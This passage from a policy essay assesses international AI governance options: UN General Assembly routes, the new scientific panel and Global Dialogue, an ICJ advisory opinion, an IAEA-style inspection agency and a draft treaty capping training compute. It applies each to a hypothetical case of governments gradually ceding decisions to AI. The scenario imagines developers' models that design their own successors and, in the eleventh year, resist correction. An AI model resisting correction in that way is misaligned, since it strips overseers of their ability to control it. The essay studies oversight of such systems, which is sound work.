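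The drawback is that the Assembly can only make recommendations to states. It can make binding decisions only about the UN itself, such as approving the budget, setting each member's share, and creating and instructing new UN bodies. A majority therefore can't make a developer open its records, but it can set up a body to study what developers do, even if their home states object.

### The scientific panel

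The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that passed without a vote on 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks candidates after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must declare conflicts of interest. They produce one report a year, and shorter briefs on particular themes when they see a need. The co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

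These terms limit what the panel can do about diffuse risk. It synthesises and analyses existing research, so it can't demand data from a developer or a bank. Its reports should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The resolution also excludes military AI from the work of both bodies. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Assembly handles military AI in separate resolutions. The test case is about banks, ministries and research, so most of it would still fall within the two bodies' remit. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have listened to their people partly because they needed them as soldiers, and the panel can't study how automating armies would affect that need.

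The resolution passed easily, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the forty members on 12 February 2026. It asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee, and 72 members did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American vote against a substantive proposal in the Security Council would have blocked it, but in the Assembly it did not stop the appointments. Two Americans and two Chinese members took seats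 on the panel.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members had written it in about a month and a half. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, she called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people from different backgrounds had to agree on it. Under the report's disclaimer, however, no member is expected to endorse every point.

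The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. By the time governments have good evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent it, a problem the panel calls an evidence dilemma.

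Several of the panel's findings are relevant to slower risks. The panel warns that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Something similar happens to the sixty governments in the test case. The panel also warns that if production shifts from labour to capital held in a few countries, governments that rely on taxing wages could run short of money. This loss of revenue is one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

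The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the comparison is imperfect because the American figure covers only the youngest workers.

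The panel admits that researchers don't know how all this adds up, which is the central question. Existing studies capture snapshots but not "the cumulative trajectory", and how one person's use of AI leads to effects on a whole society remains poorly understood. The panel can't fill this gap because it may only review studies that other people have done. It can't report how often loan officers overrule a model, for example, unless someone has already counted.

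Sudden events are easier to write about than slow, diffuse risk, which has produced no event comparable to the breach at Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel described the breach as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.

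At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. They are probably right about the long run, since the UN's climate panel has kept governments' attention for decades on similar terms. So far, the approach has not won over the US government, which voted against the panel before it had produced any work. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

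### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue was supposed to be where governments decide what to do about the panel's findings. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the figures at more than 3,000 participants and 163 delegations. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

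It mostly produced initiatives that Guterres announced himself. According to Hickok and colleagues, these were a child safety pledge, a network and a fund for building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. A United Nations transcript shows that Costa Rica made a more technical proposal, suggesting that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible ways of reporting incidents before the 2027 Dialogue. Sixty governments can't compare how much they have handed over to AI until they define "handing over" in the same way.

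A bigger obstacle is that most governments want capacity-building more than safety. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). China has also urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Governments' preference matters more than the other groups' because governments make the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that companies and campaigners take part widely in international talks on AI, but states still control the agenda, the negotiations and how commitments, which are nearly always non-binding, are carried out.

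A country whose clinics lack doctors has good reason to want AI sooner. However, this preference gives the Assembly its own agenda constraint, because members may neglect diffuse risk while trying to speed up the process that produces it.

### The Bridgetown summit

In September 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, compared with about 50 the year before and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave Goldberg these figures when explaining why the UN and Barbados were convening a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*).

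At the summit on 23 November, Guterres called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what he wanted in it: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries in implementing these. At the closing press conference, he made the more modest request that states begin discussions, dpa-AFX reported.

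Gill told Goldberg that countries would make different choices but share some features, such as terminology, comparable evaluations and lessons from serious incidents and near misses, so the framework would not be a single set of global rules. He also said that risks can arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions, not only from frontier models in a few American and Chinese laboratories. Most of the speakers at the Security Council had missed this point. A framework built on it could cover the bank as well as the developer. It could also cover risks that remain after testing, which Gill suggested countries might manage through insurance or by making themselves more resilient.

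Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued for a firmer condition of sale, that buyers be able to switch off what they have bought. An off switch would be valuable during a cyberattack. In the test case, the finance minister effectively has one already, because the ministry could cancel its contracts, but doesn't dare use it because too few officials could do the work.

None of this is binding. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal with no firm funding, and there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The proposed capacity-building fund has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges but no named donors. Guterres's successor will have to decide how hard to push the appeal.

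The Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and the second Dialogue follows in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments to reach "common understandings" about priorities. This is the first time anyone has asked the Dialogue's participants to agree on anything. The results go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue them, and on what terms. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped to create them, told Stokel-Walker that this review is the only chance to give them more power. However, states can propose new resolutions at any time.

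One such resolution might open negotiations on a treaty. In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update. A majority could start them over the home states' objections, but could not make those states join the treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after negotiations convened by the Assembly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

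### After a veto

The Assembly also has two ways to take up a matter that a veto has blocked in the Security Council. The older is the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace, any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, which meets within 24 hours. No permanent member can veto the Council's decision to call a session, because that decision is procedural. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including the use of force if the peace has already been broken.

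The Assembly's recommendations have had mixed results. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, an emergency session called for a ceasefire and set up the first UN peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew, largely because the United States put financial pressure on them. On 2 March 2022, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not. A recommendation seems to work when a powerful state is willing to back it up. It is hard to see which state would do that for a recommendation aimed at the United States and China.

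The newer route dates from April 2022, when the Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein without a vote. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days. The vetoing state can explain itself there but doesn't have to, and the Assembly need not adopt anything. A small state on the Council can therefore get an Assembly debate out of a draft resolution that it expects to be vetoed. If an elected Council member proposed yearly reports on AI in public decisions and a home state vetoed them, all 193 members would have a debate on the subject.

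Neither route adds much for diffuse risk, because both depend on a veto and the Assembly can already discuss the economic and social effects of AI at any time.

### Asking the Court

A majority in the Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what the law already requires. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly request an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state has to consent. The Court normally does need states' consent to settle disputes between them. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction, so another country would struggle to sue either of them over AI.

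The Assembly is well suited to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the subject lay outside a health agency's work. The same day, it answered a similar question from the Assembly.

An advisory opinion is not binding, although the legal duties it describes may already be. Its practical effect depends on politics. Israel did not take down its West Bank barrier after the Court found it unlawful in 2004. Britain at first dismissed the 2019 opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands, but in May 2025 signed a treaty to hand sovereignty over them to Mauritius.

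No UN body appears to have asked the Court about AI. The nearest precedent is its advisory opinion on climate change. Pacific law students campaigned for it and Vanuatu took up their campaign. The Assembly requested the opinion without a vote in March 2023, and the Court delivered it unanimously on 23 July 2025.

The judges found that every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. This duty is part of customary law, so it binds states even if they have not joined a treaty. It is a duty of due diligence, which a state meets by making a proper effort, even if harm still occurs. That effort includes passing suitable laws, enforcing them, assessing risky activities in advance and consulting other countries. The Court expects more of states with greater means.

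A private company's emissions are not the state's own act, but a state may break international law by failing to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. This idea predates climate law. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged crops and trees in the United States.

The Court also accepted that many separate acts by states and companies can together create a risk of serious harm, even when any one state's share is hard to determine. This matters for diffuse risk because a government could not escape its duty to regulate by arguing that the outcome would have been the same without its companies.

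### Whether the reasoning fits AI developers

A state must take care over dangers that it knows about or ought to know about. When the panel's report went to every government, Guterres said that "we can no longer say we did not know", and a lawyer arguing that the harm was foreseeable would quote him. The report supports that argument fairly well for autonomous systems that escape control, but less well for the slow handover, whose course the panel says researchers haven't traced. The Court did hold that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious harm. That helps the argument, but somebody still has to show that the harm is plausible.

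Causation is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because the Court treated breach and compensation separately. A court can find that a state has broken its duty to regulate without proof that the breach caused a particular injury. An injured state must prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link only if it wants compensation. That is difficult even for climate change, where governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide because each has much the same effect wherever it is emitted. AI has no comparable unit, so compensation for diffuse AI harm looks remote, but a finding that home states must supervise their developers is at least conceivable.

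The Court would have less scientific consensus to draw on for AI than it had for climate change. In the climate case it relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has been assessing research since 1988. Governments approve the summaries of that panel's reports line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to dispute in court. The AI panel has produced one preliminary report, and no government approved its text. The lack of government approval protects the panel's independence but makes its findings easier to reject.

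Two further difficulties may matter more. First, a ministry agrees to use an AI model by signing a contract, whereas pollution crosses borders without the receiving country's consent. It is hard to accuse the developer's home state of harming a government that renewed the licence every year and could have stopped. That objection doesn't apply to AI research inside the developers, since a country that bought nothing could still suffer if they lost control of their systems. Second, the duty in the climate opinion protects the environment. States also have an older and wider duty not to knowingly let their territory be used against the rights of other states, which the Court stated in 1949 in a case about mines off the Albanian coast. But no court has decided whether those rights include having officials who remain able to do their jobs.

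The general approach would therefore still apply, but the judges would have to extend the duty to a new kind of harm. If the Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion before the evidence was ready, the Court might find no duty, and developers' home states would cite that opinion for years.

The proposed framework could have some legal weight even if states never turned it into a treaty, because the Court's climate opinion allowed non-binding standards to count as evidence of what due diligence requires. If most countries agreed on how to test models and what to record about their use, a home state that ignored those standards would find it harder to claim it had made a proper effort.

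### The test case in the Assembly and the Court

In the fourth year, any of the sixty governments could ask the Assembly to take up the handover of decisions to AI. A majority could request the yearly report that a home state would block in the Security Council. The sixty governments could also get much of the information themselves, because they run the ministries in question and regulate the banks. They could find out how often officials overrule the models without asking a developer. Figures on how far AI has taken over research inside the five developers would be much harder to get, since only the developers and perhaps their home states would have them.

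A majority would be hard to assemble. Many member states would be adopting AI in their own ministries, and some would suspect that rich countries wanted a reason to hold them back. The capacity-building fund could make matters worse if it paid only for more models. If it also paid to train officials to check the models and work without them, it would be one of the few measures that directly slowed the process in the test case.

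Once the panel had several years of figures, it could publish a brief on them, and the Assembly could recommend that ministries keep enough trained staff to take decisions back. Each government could follow this advice without a home state's permission. The banks would be harder to persuade, because a bank that kept its loan officers would have higher costs than its rivals. Only national regulators could require every bank in a country to keep its loan officers.

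Suppose the Assembly also asked the Court, in the fifth year, whether home states must regulate AI research inside their developers. At the pace of the climate case, the Court would answer in the seventh or eighth year. The two home states could ignore the answer, though their legislators and judges might not. If the models began to resist correction in the eleventh year and a home state vetoed action in the Council, the Assembly could meet within a day and call on both states to shut the models down, but it could not force them to. Governments that had gathered the yearly figures would at least know which of their ministries could keep working without the models.

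## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly has inspectors who could check what the chips in a data centre are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants for more than sixty years, and politicians who want an international authority for AI often take it as their model. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries asked for a similar body for AI, and researchers had already drafted a treaty that would create one. Both proposals focus mainly on how capable AI systems become, but the test case is mainly about how far people come to depend on them, which is much harder to inspect.

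### How the IAEA works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to make sure its help wasn't used to make weapons. Its statute doesn't extend to AI, so AI would need its own agency. Most IAEA inspections now follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs. Every other party promises not to acquire any and must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

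Under this agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts by weighing and sampling the material, and they seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

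Nuclear material accounts are only useful if the state has declared all its material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places a state hasn't declared. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it. The five nuclear-weapon states, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, also choose which of their civilian sites to open, so inspectors have the least access there.

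The IAEA's Board of Governors, drawn from 35 member states, usually meets five times a year and receives regular reports on safeguards. A slow problem would therefore keep returning to its agenda, which doesn't happen at the Security Council. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, and no state has a veto. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the Board can demand compliance, withdraw technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. It also reports the breach to the Security Council. The Board can't order sanctions or fine the company that runs a reactor, so any serious punishment depends on the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

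### What happened with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Samples from its Yongbyon site pointed to several batches over several years, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

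On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. China voted against this but lost, 28 to two. But China had a veto in the Council, and the resolution that passed on 11 May merely called on North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. The Board reported it to the Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council first ordered sanctions under Chapter VII on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

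The inspectors took about nine months to catch North Korea's false declaration. The Security Council took more than thirteen years after that to impose sanctions, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. An AI agency that reported to the Council would be in a worse position, because North Korea needed a permanent member to protect it, while the United States and China could use their own vetoes to protect their developers.

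### What the political leaders asked for

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on loss of control, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN's headquarters. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

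Twenty-two signatories backed the call at its launch, including the presidents or heads of government of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The list stayed open. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that by late October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, presumably this one.

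None of the Security Council's permanent members signed at the launch. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as a push for binding safety measures, but the leaders promised only to explore the new institution. Guterres repeated that request to member states the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He also welcomed a brief on AI safety and loss of human control that the UN's scientific panel had just published.

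States could set a capability threshold for models that run AI research without help, and the developers in the test case would eventually cross it. The agency could then call a meeting. But a bank whose loan officers have stopped overruling its model crosses no capability threshold, because the model might be the same one the bank bought three years earlier.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

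Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their treaty would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

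An inspector can't apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100 processor.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
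|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

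These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using these models.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a company with an unregistered cluster of about this size could reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting a training run, in just over a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register.

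Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks, using resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and reruns of work that operators had declared. It could also require slow connections between chips, which, with 2025 methods, are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

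Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Nuclear safeguards are a fair precedent for the cameras, but they don't show that inspectors could reliably tell one computation from another. The draft leaves the new body to develop much of the technology for doing that.

### Who could block an inspection

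The draft agreement differs most from the IAEA in its decision-making. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

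Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than twenty such visits a year. However, both Council members would have to approve each one, so the United States could block inspections of American sites and China could block inspections of Chinese ones. Unlike this Council, the IAEA's Board can outvote a country that objects, even the one under suspicion, as it outvoted China over North Korea.

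Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt that either country would otherwise join. Each country's intelligence services would also do their own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Either country could veto a visit, but the veto would itself be evidence, and the other could respond with sanctions or eventually by disrupting the project. This is closer to an arms-control deal between two rivals than to the IAEA. It might work for a secret data centre, but it gives other countries very little, since they would have no vote on the rules and no way to pursue a complaint that both members wanted to ignore.

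In June 1946 the United States proposed a nuclear agency without this problem. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and said that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, reports that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. A limit on training could provoke the same suspicion in China, since the United States is well ahead in computing power. Washington worries instead that a halt would give up its lead.

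Hatz also describes milder arrangements based on controlling computing power. One is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly restrict exports of essential components to non-members. This wouldn't need a world body with inspectors everywhere, but it would let a club of advanced countries decide who gets chips. Critics have long objected to similar control in nuclear governance.

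### Why counting suits a ban on training

An agency can verify a limit on training because large-scale training needs a lot of physical equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and two or three firms supply most of the memory used with these processors. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Finding existing chips would be harder, but Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, and that sites with 100,000 are hard to hide. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

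However, the comparison with uranium is imperfect because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more dangerous next year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, in four years. Sixteen unregistered H100s could do that in nine days.

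This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. The group is fairly small, perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a ban on research would be hard to defend in a democracy, as the draft's commentary more or less concedes. Without the research restrictions, though, the other limits would gradually stop working.

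### Harm from permitted models

The larger difficulty for diffuse risk is that the draft deliberately leaves existing AI services running. It does so for good reasons, since people find them useful and governments would be even less likely to sign a treaty that took them away. Scher and colleagues also say that checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. In the test case, banks and ministries could hand all their decisions to AI without any of them training a model, and the agency might correctly report every year that all chips were accounted for.

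The bargain of nuclear governance makes this worse. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with reactors, medicine and research, so the spread of peaceful uses was a sign that the bargain was working. AI proposals tend to copy this. The leaders' appeal says that controls must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and Chips for Peace would share the benefits. Under the draft treaty, the right to keep large clusters running is a reason to join. These incentives make sense if the danger comes from a few forbidden projects, but diffuse risk comes from the permitted uses, so an agency that rewarded its members with more AI would encourage the process it ought to be watching.

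Supporters of a halt can reply that people can only hand over work that a model can do, so if capability stops rising, the range of jobs that AI can take stops growing. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to help against mass unemployment as well as misuse. They also suggest that governments might refuse to lift it until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power, which would at least put diffuse risk on the agenda.

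This reply works better for some jobs than for others. It works poorly for credit and public contracts, because banks have used statistical scores to judge borrowers for decades and the models of 2025 could already compare bids for a road. A halt could still do some good there, since a bank whose model never improved would have time to learn where the model goes wrong and keep loan officers for those cases. But people might also trust a familiar model more as it got cheaper every year.

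The reply is more persuasive for AI research, which the draft restricts directly. But the commentary assumed in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption looks weak now that OpenAI's agents do more days of work than its researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do much of the research, an agency has to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train them. They think this would be more invasive and might become impossible.

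Delay weakens the reply in all these fields. If the doubling rate that the UN's scientific panel cited has held, the software tasks that models can complete have become roughly four to ten times longer in the thirteen months since the draft appeared, and a halt that started now would permit all of that growth.

### Criticisms of the nuclear comparison

Supporters of the comparison include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites. Their *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. But Hatz found many critics, who object, among other things, that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably.

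Private firms own many of the reactors and chemical plants that inspectors visit, and they let inspectors in because national law requires it. The United States passed such a law for chemical weapons in 1998, and its own nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. These precedents weaken a common objection to applying the IAEA's inspection model to AI, which is that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments built the bomb. A state could likewise require its AI developers to admit inspectors. It might not want to, because it may expect those developers to give it a strategic lead, which no government ever expected of its chemical companies.

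Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, makes a sharper version of this objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says governments are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the breach at Hugging Face. In the test case, though, nobody breaks into anything, so a prosecutor would have no one to charge.

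Others object that governments don't agree on the danger. Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. No such understanding exists for AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing and propose starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. They also think some governments would support a halt for reasons other than fear of a machine takeover. A modestly encouraging precedent is that, according to Hatz, great powers seriously considered proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive.

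A shared fear could also develop faster than it did with nuclear weapons. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives rather than serve as anyone's tool. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe this, neither would see any advantage in building one first. But this fear of superintelligence would do little to produce an agreement on diffuse risk, because a government that automates its tax office early still expects to gain from it.

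The third objection concerns the NPT's record. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. But President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, as do American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this record isn't good enough for superintelligence, because a single failure could be fatal, so their draft is stricter than the NPT and restricts what non-members may buy. An agreement with similar gaps would be much more useful against diffuse risk. If fifty of the sixty countries in the test case kept enough trained officials, the other ten would still be in trouble, but the world would be much safer.

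Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Material accounting looks like such a policy. Although it could transfer quite well to large training runs, a ministry's dependence on a model has no obvious unit equivalent to a kilogram of plutonium.

### The test case before an inspection agency

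Suppose the draft treaty takes effect in the first year, with both home states on the Executive Council. The five developers stop their large training runs, and their researchers can no longer openly use models to design better ones. The banks and ministries keep the models they have. By the fourth year the register of chips is complete, and one government asks the agency why its own officials hardly ever overrule the models any more.

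The inspectors could show that more chips were running models than before, and the operators' declarations might reveal some of the customers. But the amount of computation would be a poor measure of influence, since making a short video can take more of it than assessing many loans. To find out who was really making decisions, the agency would have to visit thousands of banks and ministries in sixty countries as well as the data centres. The treaty gives it no authority to do that, and either home state could veto any extension of its powers.

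An agency with only the powers in the leaders' appeal would do less about research and no more about the banks. It might call a meeting in the sixth year, when the developers' models began choosing their own experiments, but the home states could attend, agree that the matter was serious and take no action.

The draft treaty would do the most good in the eleventh year. If the ban had held, the developers would probably not have models that design their own successors and resist correction. If somebody had built one anyway, the agency would know where nearly all the large clusters were. The draft also provides for equipment that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely. If both home states agreed and the Council acted quickly, this could stop a dangerous system within hours. Inspectors could use the register to identify which chips to shut down, but not to find out which of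 them a finance ministry needed to pay its pensions.

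## A standard-setting body that certifies countries

An inspection agency would struggle to visit thousands of banks and ministries, but nearly every government already employs people who supervise its banks. An international body could leave the visits to these supervisors and check how well they do the job. It would write safety standards, which its members would put into national law and apply to their own companies. It would then assess each country, certify those that met the standards and name those that didn't. Members would restrict trade in AI with any country that failed.

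Governments already cooperate in roughly this way on money laundering, aviation and shipping. The record in those fields is good enough to take seriously, but people in all three knew fairly well what a failure looked like, which is not true of slow AI risk.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Trager (2026) reports in *Foreign Affairs* that the FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

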